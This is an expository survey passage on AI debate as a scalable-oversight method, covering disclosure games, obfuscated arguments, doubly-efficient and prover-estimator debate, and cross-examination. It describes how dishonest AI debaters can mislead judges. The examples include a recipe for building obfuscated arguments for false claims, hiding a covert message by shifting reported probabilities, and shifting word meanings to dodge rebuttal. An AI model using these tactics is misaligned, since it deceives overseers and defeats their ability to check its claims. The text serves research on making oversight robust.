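A designer can satisfy the last condition by writing it into the judge's rule. If silence always counts as a score of 0.2, Alice gains by showing any higher score, even if the judge is a simple program that doesn't reason about her motives.

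The judge doesn't need even this rule if the opponent has access to the same report. Suppose the judge naively assumes a score of 0.6 when nobody shows the report. Alice shows any higher score and Bob any lower one, so the verdict always reflects the true score. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied this kind of competition and found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, a decision-maker needs less prior knowledge and less skill at seeing through their motives. But this helps only with facts that both sides have. If Bob has never seen the report, the judge again has to interpret Alice's silence.

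#### When a debater may have no evidence

Unravelling stops early if Alice may have nothing to show. Suppose she has a report only half the time, and whether she has one is unrelated to the score. Of ten equally likely cases, five have no report and an average score of 0.6, and the other five have one report for each score. In equilibrium she hides the 0.2 and the 0.4, so the expected score after silence is

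(5 × 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4)/7 ≈ 0.51.

Alice shows a report worth 0.6 because silence would get her only 0.51, and she hides one worth 0.4. The judge can't tell whether a silent Alice is hiding a bad report or has none, so an Alice with no report gets 0.51 instead of the 0.6 she would get if the judge knew she had none. The designer could force her to show every report by counting silence as 0.2, but then an Alice with no report would win 20 percent of the time instead of 60.

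When neither debater has proof, the judge must decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a claim is true with probability 1/2. If it is true, Alice can prove it with probability 0.8, and if it is false, Bob can disprove it with probability 0.4. In the remaining cases, neither has any proof, and the claim is false three times out of four, because Alice would probably have had proof of a true one. A judge who rules against Alice in these cases makes a mistake in 10 percent of all debates, compared with 30 percent for a judge who rules against Bob.

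Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compared adversarial procedures with an arbitrator's own investigation. The adversarial procedure did better, even if the arbitrator was on average as well informed as the two parties, because the arbitrator could place the burden of proof effectively. In the example, if a judge investigated alone and found proof 60 percent of the time, the average for Alice and Bob, the judge would have to guess in the other 40 percent of debates and would be wrong in half of those, or 20 percent of all debates.

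AI developers may find it hard to meet the conditions for unravelling. A judge often can't tell whether a model lacks a piece of evidence or is withholding it, particularly if it is something the model could have learned in training. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests using work on cheap talk and verifiable disclosure to study debate. One of its questions is under what assumptions debate protocols fail when an AI with its own objectives chooses what to reveal.

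### A listener with time for two arguments

A judge with little time has to draw conclusions from what the debaters leave out, even if every argument is true and both debaters know all the facts. Glazer and Rubinstein studied such a case in *Debates and Decisions* (2001). The question depends on five facts, each favouring Alice or Bob, and the debater with at least three should win. Both debaters know all five facts and can't lie, but each can cite only facts in their own favour, and the listener can hear only two arguments in total. There are 32 possible states, and the aim is to find a rule that gives the wrong verdict in as few of them as possible. A state in which the wrong side wins half the time counts as half a mistake.

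| Format | Fewest mistakes in 32 states |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both give one argument simultaneously | 5 |
| One gives an argument and the other replies | 3 |

Under the best rule for a single speaker, Alice wins if she cites two facts from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5}. If she has three facts in her favour, she can always do this, because at least two of them must be in the same group. The rule gives the wrong result only in the four states where she has exactly two facts in her favour and both are in the same group.

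With a reply, this rule makes only three mistakes:

| Alice cites | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If Alice cites fact 1 and Bob cannot cite fact 2, the listener learns that fact 2 also favours Alice. Alice wrongly wins if only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, favour her, and wrongly loses if only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour her.

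Under this rule, Alice wins if she cites fact 1 and Bob replies with fact 3. She also wins if they swap facts, so that she cites fact 3 and Bob replies with fact 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model is sequential and has this strange property. The strength of a reply depends on which argument it answers, even when the facts are independent and equally important.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 people to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better, with one expert report for each weekday. The opponent had cited Tuesday's report, and the subjects could answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69 percent thought Wednesday's was the better reply, although the two reports were equally informative.

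Simultaneous speech does worst because the listener learns less from a missing counterargument. Bob may have had the right one but guessed wrongly which argument Alice would make. Under one of the best simultaneous rules, Alice wins unless Bob cites a neighbour of the fact she cites, counting 5 and 1 as neighbours. If she has facts 1 and 2, Bob has to guess whether to cite 5, which answers 1, or 3, which answers 2. This is a form of Matching Pennies, so each wins half the time, although Bob should win because he has three facts.

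### What a debater loses by not knowing the other side's arguments

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) compares debaters who know each other's available arguments with debaters who know only their own. In the paper's example, a politician asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage helps productivity. The politician has time to check four historical cases from each. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which.

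Both economists can easily find four cases, so the politician needs a rule that favours the one with more to choose from. For example, the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven-letter names. Name length has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have cases from such countries.

If each debater knows only its own arguments, the judge can rank all possible submissions at random, publish the ranking and let the higher-ranked submission win. Each debater then submits its highest-ranked option, whatever the opponent might have. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 and 70 ways to choose four from 8, so the wrong economist wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2 percent. If the politician asked each economist for only one case, the probability would be 8/40, or 20 percent.

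The judge can do better if the debaters know each other's options. The judge highlights a few possible submissions at random and lets highlighted ones beat the rest. For each pair of highlighted submissions, the judge picks the winner at random in advance. The debater with more options probably has one that beats every highlighted submission available to the opponent, but has to know the opponent's options to find it. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this kind reduces the error in the example to at most 0.0035 percent.

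The difference holds in general. Suppose the side that should win has at least m arguments and the other side has at most n. When the debaters know each other's arguments, the lowest achievable error falls faster than any power of n/m as n/m shrinks. When they don't, in some debates no rule gets the error below n/(2m).

With private information, giving the right side more arguments can make the verdict less reliable. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, the wrong side can play only one move of rock-paper-scissors, and the right side can play only the move that beats it. Under the normal rules, the right side then always wins. If the right side can play all three moves, it can no longer infer the opponent's move from its own, and every rule gives the wrong verdict at least one time in six.

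The judge can also benefit when the debaters randomise. In another example, any rule that allows the debaters a pure equilibrium in every case has an error of at least 10 percent, but a rule that makes them randomise in some cases has an error of 5 percent. A designer therefore shouldn't reject a protocol just because its equilibrium is mixed. Finding the best rule is hard, since even deciding whether a perfect one exists is NP-complete.

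These results assume that the judge can commit to any rule over pairs of complete strategies. In a sequential debate, the judge sees only the branch the debaters take and can't reward Bob for a reply he would have given to a different argument.

### How much a second debater's knowledge adds

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) gives a formula for how much debate gains over reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the two debating models know different things. In RLAIF, a single model improves its output according to an AI's assessment of it against written principles.

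Young represents each possible output as a vector and the principles as a direction w of length 1. The further an output points along w, the higher its score. Alice's knowledge limits her outputs to a certain subspace, and K, her best score alone, is the length of the part of w that lies in this subspace. Bob's subspace may contain directions that hers lacks. Let η be the length of the part of w that lies in these extra directions. Because the extra directions are at right angles to Alice's subspace, Pythagoras' theorem gives √(K² + η²) as the best score with both models' knowledge. If Alice is at least as good as Bob on her own, the advantage of debate is

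Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

| η, when K = 0.6 | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.071 |
| 0.6 | 0.249 |

For small η, the advantage is approximately η²/(2K), so slightly different models gain almost nothing. When η is much larger than K, the advantage is close to η. If the models have identical knowledge, the advantage is zero. Irving and colleagues recommend self-play with a single set of weights because it makes the debaters equally capable, but Young concludes that it removes the benefit of debate.

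This conclusion depends on a judge who scores every output perfectly. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for judges who can't do that, and even two identical debaters can help such a judge by pointing out each other's errors. The formula also assumes that debaters pool their knowledge at equilibrium, and Young describes it as a ceiling on how much different knowledge could add.

Debaters who want to win may not pool what they know. Young shows this with a game in which Alice and then Bob choose whether to contribute private knowledge to a joint answer or argue only for their own position. For example, the answer might score 1 if both contribute, 0.7 if neither does and 0.2 if only one does. Each debater receives this score, plus a bonus λ if it argues only for its own position.

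Bob would match a contribution from Alice as long as λ is below 0.8. Alice compares 1 with 0.7 + λ, so she contributes only if λ is below 0.3. When λ is between 0.3 and 0.8, the joint answer fails because Alice doesn't contribute, even though Bob would have cooperated. Standard debate rewards winning, not a good joint answer, so it is a poor way to combine two halves of a solution, even if it is good at exposing errors in a complete one.

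### Experiments with unequal knowledge

Most experiments described as having unequal information hide something from the judge, not from a debater. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) gives a standard definition of *information-asymmetric debate*, in which both debaters read a text and the judge sees only the transcript. The texts and questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Hiding the text from the judge doesn't make the debaters' information imperfect.

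Debate has done best in experiments of this type. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* surveys earlier work and reports that debate beats *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for a single answer, when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. It also reports that debate doesn't consistently beat judges who answer alone when the debaters have no such text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in that case debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

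When the judge can't see the text, part of debate's advantage probably comes from the judge learning what the text says. A judge who has never read a story can learn a lot from two debaters quoting it, even if neither exposes a flaw in the other's reasoning. Such experiments are therefore weaker evidence about the cases debate is meant for, in which the judge has the relevant material but can't evaluate it.

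Two recent experiments hid no text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate but fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The gain from debate is real but modest, since guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

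Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit in their experiment came from training the debaters, which most earlier experiments had not done. Since they used self-play, their result is also evidence that debate can be useful between models with the same knowledge.

A separate experiment would give the two debaters different information. Young wrote in March 2026 that no current work studied this empirically. An experimenter could give each debater a different half of a story and compare the results with debates in which both have read all of it. If the bluffing example is a good guide, debaters would sometimes make claims that their half doesn't support and waste some challenges on true claims. Using models fine-tuned on different subjects, such as medicine and law, would be more realistic, but it would be harder to establish what each model knows.

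### Private goals

A debater may also have a private goal beyond winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. She wins and the verdict is right, but the judge also comes to believe that poor maintenance was the cause, which nobody debated. If her opponent Bob doesn't know about her second goal, the game has imperfect information. It is also no longer zero-sum, because Alice's gain from spreading the belief need not be a loss for Bob.

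Holland and colleagues analyse this in the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, where Alice reports a probability at each step of a long computation and Bob objects if a report is too far off. Alice can send a hidden yes-or-no message by shifting every report slightly up or down. If the shift Δ is small enough, an honest Bob will almost never object, and the bounds on Alice's chance of winning are the same as for honest reports. The information leaked to the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the judge has the whole message. Even in the most lenient case, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so the guaranteed leak is large only after millions of steps.

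Their partial remedy lets Bob also object to the average error over the last W steps. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average, but a constant shift doesn't. With W = 256, Alice has less than a 1 percent chance of winning if she uses the largest shift that was previously safe, whereas an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the longer stretch. The remedy also wouldn't catch Alice in the bridge debate, where all the evidence she presents is accurate and only her selection is biased.

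## Debaters with limited computing power

A debater can also fail to work out a fact from information it already has, because doing so would take too much computing. This is what Irving and colleagues mean when they say that limited capacity can make a perfect-information game act like an imperfect-information one. The information sets stay the same, since the debater has read every move. But if two histories differ only in a way it can't compute, it has to treat them alike, as if they were in the same information set.

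### A move that Bob can read but not decode

Suppose Alice speaks first in the software debate but may submit her argument in encoded form. She publishes the product of two large primes, chosen at random except that the smaller one ends in 1 or 3 if she is citing the tests (a1) and in 7 or 9 if she is citing the review (a2). After Bob gives his rebuttal, Alice reveals the primes. She can't change her argument at that point, because a number has only one factorisation into primes.

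Formally, this game has perfect information, because Bob sees the number Alice published. With unlimited computing power, he would factor it, read her argument and choose the best reply, so the value of the game would be 0.4. But no published method can factor the product of two randomly chosen primes with several hundred digits each in a reasonable time. With realistic computing power, Bob learns nothing useful from the number, so Alice can win with a probability of about 0.567, as in the simultaneous debate.

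The table lists all of Bob's plans that depend only on Alice's argument:

| | Always b1 | Always b2 | Decode; b1 against a1, b2 against a2 | Decode; b2 against a1, b1 against a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Alice plays a2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The 0.4 at the bottom right is a saddle point, so the full game has a pure equilibrium. If Bob can't factor the number, he can't use the two columns on the right. That leaves the table from the simultaneous debate, which has no saddle point. Limiting Bob's strategies has removed the pure equilibrium, although the rules and the judge haven't changed.

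Backward induction works only if Bob knows which branch he is on. Here he can't work that out, although his best reply on each branch is easy to carry out.

If each debater chooses from a finite set of programs, Nash's theorem still guarantees a mixed equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* models debaters this way and suggests that the set could contain all language models of a certain architecture and size. In equilibrium, a debater may have to draw a model at random before each debate, whereas training normally produces one model per debater.

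### Sharing activations

Irving and colleagues compare debaters to chess players, who both see the board but not each other's thoughts. They suggest giving each debater the other's *activations* from earlier turns. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. The two debaters then become, in effect, one agent competing against itself. Training has to treat the shared activations as fixed inputs, since otherwise it could adjust Alice's activations directly to change what Bob says.

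In the coded debate, the activations from Alice's turn would probably reveal which argument she chose. If Bob could read them, he would pick the right rebuttal, and the value would return to 0.4. A Bob with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from reading them, since he could decode the argument anyway.

Irving and colleagues expect shared activations to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob may learn that Alice believes her claim is false, but he still needs an argument the judge can follow. He also has to understand her activations, which should be easiest if both debaters are the same model. Even with the activations held fixed, training might favour an Alice whose thoughts are hard to read, because she would win more often. Bob also can't learn from the activations where an argument fails if Alice doesn't know either.

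### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters in their experiments with people could often create *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the flaw.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is flawed. In each of ten rounds, Bob challenges half of the remaining steps, and the judge then checks the one step left. If Bob can locate the flaw, he always reaches it. If he can't, and challenges a random half each time, he reaches it with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so Alice wins 99.9 percent of the time.

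Repeating the debate doesn't solve this, because it takes about 3,070 debates to have a 95 percent chance of exposing the flaw, while the judge could check every step with 1,024 checks. If the judge initially gives the argument a 50 percent chance of being sound, seeing one correct step in a single debate should raise this to only 50.02 percent.

#### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic, where "X ⇒ Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is true with probability one half, as far as either debater can tell. She then claims that A is true and that A ⇒ F. If A is false, her claim that A is true is the flaw. If A is true, the flaw is A ⇒ F. She can defend both claims in the same way, using new statements B and C:

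| Alice's claim | False only if |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be false. After ten rounds of splitting, Alice has 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and she knows no more than Bob about which one it is.

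Informally, the trick is to choose a sub-claim that is probably true if Alice's answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build arguments this way for all the physics questions they studied.

#### Why the judge can't just reject them

Bob can tell the judge that Alice's argument has a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two secret primes. Bob says the number has prime factors, and cites a fast test and a proof that the test works. Alice says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows one of Alice's two claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. Alice replies that Bob's proof must also have a mistake somewhere, though she can't find it.

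Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could see that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. Their honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were also long and a single error could make them fail. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps when less than half of each was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to rule for the honest side on a single step.

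#### When the author knows where the flaw is

If Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, its location is private information, like the quality of her evidence in the bluffing example. If Bob always challenged the first half, Alice would put the flaw in the second, so he has to randomise which half he challenges.

If neither debater knows where the flaw is, both can average over its possible locations, just as they can average over possible judges when neither knows who the judge is. Every sequence of challenges gives Bob the same chance of winning, so he doesn't need to randomise. The game again has a pure equilibrium, but a dishonest Alice almost always wins in it.

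| Who can locate the flaw | Bob's chance of reaching it | Must Bob randomise? | Can Alice's activations help him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | No | He doesn't need them |
| Only Alice | 1/1,024 | Yes | Yes, if he can read them |
| Neither | 1/1,024 | No | No |

#### The cost to the theory

Obfuscated arguments undermine the result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, because that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only answers to problems in the class MA. For these problems, a debater can write out the whole argument in polynomial length, and a judge who may toss coins can check it in polynomial time.

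Even an argument of polynomial length may be too long in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) notes that an AI system's reasoning can be short even when the version a person could judge is too long for the system to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether their judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited computing power.

### Doubly-efficient debate

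*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by limiting debate to computations that an honest debater can carry out in full. Suppose the debaters and the judge have agreed on instructions for a computation with 1,024 steps. Alice gives the final result and the state of the computation after step 512. Bob then picks a half, and they continue as in the debate about counting primes until a single step is left, which the judge checks.

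Bob runs all 1,024 steps himself, so if Alice's result is wrong, he knows which half to challenge. If her midpoint is wrong, the first half contains an error, and if it is right, the second half does. The instructions determine every step, so Alice can't invent steps that are hard to check. For a computation with T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T.

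The formal definition specifies an honest strategy for each debater, and both strategies must run in polynomial time. If the correct answer is yes, honest Alice must win with probability at least c, which is more than one half, against every possible Bob. If the correct answer is no, Alice's probability of winning against honest Bob must be at most s, which is less than one half, whatever strategy she uses. The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. In the protocol above, c is 1 and s is 0.

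This guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium, which can disappear when the set of available strategies shrinks, as in the coded debate. A strategy that wins against every opponent still wins if the opponent has fewer options, as long as the honest debater can still carry it out.

In return, the honest debater must be able to produce an argument that people could check from beginning to end. For example, an AI programmer would have to document why every part of its code works. The protocol doesn't help a system that has learned from experience that a design is sound but can't write out the reasons.

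### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to keep arguments short without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. The debate has these steps:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average if his estimate favours her answer.
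2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to each combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would be true. Alice gains if the result differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
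5. Alice picks a sub-claim to debate next, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, the judge's verdict on the remaining claim replaces the random draw.

| Move | What the mover's strategy takes into account |
|---|---|
| Alice's opening answer | The question |
| Bob's opening estimate | The question, but not Alice's answer |
| Alice's objection to an estimate | The question, the current claim and Bob's estimate for it |
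| Bob's estimates for the sub-claims | The question and the sub-claims, but not Alice's latest objection |
| Alice's choice of sub-claim | Bob's new estimates as well |

In the argument with 1,024 steps, Bob can win without finding the flaw. He knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it probability 0. When Alice splits the argument in two, he says that exactly one half contains the flaw and that it is equally likely to be either one, so each half is correct with probability 0.5. If Alice continues with one half, he gives each of its two parts a 0.75 probability of being correct. After ten rounds, he gives the remaining step a probability of 1,023/1,024.

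Bob's estimates are consistent from round to round, so Alice gains nothing on average from the random draws. In the last round she can say that his estimate is too low. She gains 1/1,024 if the step is correct and loses 1,023/1,024 if it is the flawed one. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes also average to 0.

If Alice knew where the flaw was, she could choose the sound half and correctly say that 0.5 was too low. The theorem therefore lets Bob consult Alice's strategy when he forms his estimates, so he can use whatever she can compute. It covers an author who knows where the flaw is, but only if Bob has access to a model like Alice.

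#### The stability assumption

An honest Alice needs an argument that is not too sensitive to small errors. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is *ρ-stable* if the main answer is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ each round so that Alice gains more from exposing a false estimate than she lost in earlier rounds.

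The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds:

| How the sub-claims support the main claim | ρ | ρᵈ with ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five studies agree, and any three would be enough | 5/3 | About 165 |
| Both halves of an argument must be correct | 2 | 1,024 |
| All of five steps must be correct | 5 | About 9.8 million |

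For an argument split into halves that must both be correct, ρᵈ is 1,024, the same as with random challenges. In that case, prover-estimator debate gives the right incentive but doesn't make the signal easier to find. It has a large advantage only if the sub-claims support the main claim independently, as the five studies do.

#### The theorem and its equilibrium

The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty gives her an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. It also shows that for every strategy of Alice's, stable or not, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. If she answers 80 percent correctly, Bob can therefore limit her to little more than 80 percent of the payoff that honesty guarantees.

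The second part lets Bob's strategy depend on Alice's, so the equilibrium is a *Stackelberg equilibrium* with Alice as the leader. Alice commits to the strategy that will serve her best, knowing that Bob will see it and choose his best reply. With finitely many strategies, at least one has the best worst case for Alice, so this kind of equilibrium exists even if no pure Nash equilibrium does. In the coded debate, if Alice had to commit to one definite argument, she would cite the review and win with probability 0.4.

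The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, to imitate this order in training. Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium of this kind, but the conditions are strict. With ρ = 5/3, ten rounds and a target of 95 percent, each assumption about Alice's arguments may fail on at most about one question in 27,600. Training must also come so close to equilibrium that neither debater could gain 0.00004 by switching strategies.

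The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to find him. The proof repeatedly improves his estimates by comparing them with the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice. The bound on his size also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99. A better construction might lower the bound, but for now a debate about a large scientific literature would have to group the studies into a few sub-claims.

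The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the earlier preprint's main theorem. The earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities, but the corrected one limits the overall probability of an error in each sub-claim.

### Do real arguments have this stability?

Many sound arguments are not stable. A mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong, and a program can fail because of one bug. Barnes and Christiano warned in 2020 that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to check with random challenges.

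*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* replies that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Bob can still defeat an unstable argument that is wrong, but the protocol also rejects unstable arguments that are right, because it can't distinguish the two. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if many unstable ones exist. The paper also considers it reasonable to distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise human judgments all being correct. For mathematical sub-claims, it suggests requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

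This is a good answer for questions that depend on independent evidence, and Lean could handle many of the exact questions. Neither covers long arguments that are informal and fragile, such as a case that a complicated plan has no dangerous side effects. Alice would receive almost no payoff for a correct argument like this, though the developer would at least see from her low average payoff that training had not succeeded.

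The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgment as a black box. Under this limit, checking an argument with sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, with an error probability of at most ε, requires at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments. For an argument with 1,024 steps that must all be correct, an error rate of 10 percent requires at least 819 judgments.

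This bound holds even if Bob is honest, sees every sub-claim and cooperates with the judge. It includes both the judgments Bob predicts and those the judge makes. It therefore also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which reduces the judge's work but requires Bob to go through the whole computation. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or some known structure in human judgments.

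*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested whether training can find the honest equilibrium of prover-estimator debate. Alice and Bob both started as Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and debated questions about long texts from QuALITY. Stronger models stood in for the judge. Bob learned after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth batch, which matches the leader-follower order. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or gave no useful information, rather than becoming honest.

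Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives at an equilibrium don't ensure that training will reach it, and that larger models alone would not solve the problem. Their experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. The theorem requires Alice to answer every sub-claim correctly, which a model with a billion parameters probably can't do. Training also rewarded Bob for accurate estimates instead of using the protocol's zero-sum payoffs, so the debaters played a slightly different game from the one the theorem describes.

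## Questioning separated copies of a debater

Cross-examination deliberately hides information from a debater. Bob questions a copy of Alice that has read only the early part of the debate, so the copy can't tailor its answer to what has happened since. Barnes and colleagues adopted the rule because dishonest debaters in their experiments with people kept winning by changing what their words meant.

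### An iceberg with two meanings

In the team's first debates, which were free-form, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the judge away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team therefore made each round narrow the debate to a single claim. But a 250-character argument leaves little room for definitions, and the dishonest side could exploit this.

One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. Alice, the dishonest debater, argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Her argument has two steps. Step 1 is that the iceberg's displacement increases, and step 2 is that the water spills over if it does. Whether each step is true depends on what "the iceberg" means:

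| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | True | False |
| The ice and the air inside it | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both steps true. If Bob attacks step 1, Alice says she meant only the ice, and if he attacks step 2, she says she meant the ice and the air. Bob can try to explain the switch, but the judge then has to keep two steps and two definitions in mind, and Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The judge can't rule against all vague claims, because honest arguments of this length are vague too.

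Bob could ask Alice in the main debate what she means. This works if one answer makes her meaning clear. In a harder subject, her answer may contain other unclear terms, and she can then shift the meaning of one of those.

### How the questioning works

Before he attacks either step, Bob asks a copy of Alice from the moment she finished writing her argument whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The question and the answer can each have up to 200 characters, and the judge sees them only if Bob quotes them.

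If the copy says Alice meant only the ice, Bob attacks step 2. If it says she meant the ice and the air, he attacks step 1. If Alice then defends herself with the other meaning, Bob shows the judge the copy's answer, which contradicts her defense. If the copy refuses to answer, Bob can rephrase the question and eventually quote the refusal, since a debater who wouldn't say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on it later.

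The copy doesn't know which step Bob will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that step. In the team's example about counting primes, the dishonest debater claimed that there were two primes "between 5 and 10". When asked which endpoints this included, the debater chose numbers above 5 and up to 10. The claim was then false, since 7 is the only prime in that range. Another definition could have made the claim true, but then the debater's ranges would no longer have added up to the whole.

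### A computation too large to show the judge

Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination also raises the theoretical limit of debate from PSPACE to a class called NEXP. They consider a computation that takes exponentially many steps and uses more memory than the judge can read. Alice can only vaguely describe the memory at any point, which gives her the same freedom that the word "iceberg" gives her.

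For example, a program might have a row of four cells, each containing 0 or 1. The first cell never changes. At every step, each other cell becomes 1 if it and its left neighbour had different values, and 0 otherwise. If the row starts as 1 0 0 0, the last cell contains 0 after four steps, but Alice claims it contains 1.

Without cross-examination, Bob asks for the two values that produced this 1. Alice says that after step 3, cell 3 contained 0 and cell 4 contained 1. The value for cell 4 is correct, but the one for cell 3 is a new lie. When Bob asks about cell 3, she supports its false value with another lie about step 2. Each answer adds a lie about the previous step, until Alice lies about the starting row, which the judge can check. This takes four questions here, but 2¹⁰⁰ questions for a program with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. In a visible debate, Bob would normally save time by asking for the whole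 row at the midpoint, but that row may also have 2¹⁰⁰ cells.

Now suppose Bob can question separated copies of Alice from the start of the debate, each about one cell. Together, their answers form a table:

| After step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A table with the right first row and a wrong final value must break the program's rule somewhere. In this example, it breaks the rule at cell 4 after step 3, where the value should be 1 because cells 3 and 4 contained 1 and 0 one step earlier. Bob steers the debate to these three cells, and Alice has to tell the judge what they contain. If she repeats her copies' answers, the judge sees that they break the rule. If she changes one, Bob quotes the copy that contradicts her.

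Bob can find a broken step without asking about every cell. Barnes and colleagues assume that he can predict the copies' answers, because both debaters are copies of the same model. He therefore knows which half of the computation contains a broken step, challenges that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

Even if Alice's copies answer at random, one of the two values for each cell comes up at least half the time, and Bob can treat that value as the table's entry. If Alice contradicts it in the main debate, he repeats the question until a copy gives the table's value. The probability that at least one of ten copies does so is at least 1,023/1,024. Bob can't catch an honest Alice in a contradiction this way, because all her copies give the true value.

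The same method works when Alice can choose part of the table. Suppose a short rule describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to give all neighbours different colours. Each copy of Alice names the colour of one country. If no such colouring exists, the copies must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and Bob points to that pair. The copies have to be separate because a single copy that heard both questions would name two different colours. Such problems belong to NEXP, the class in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

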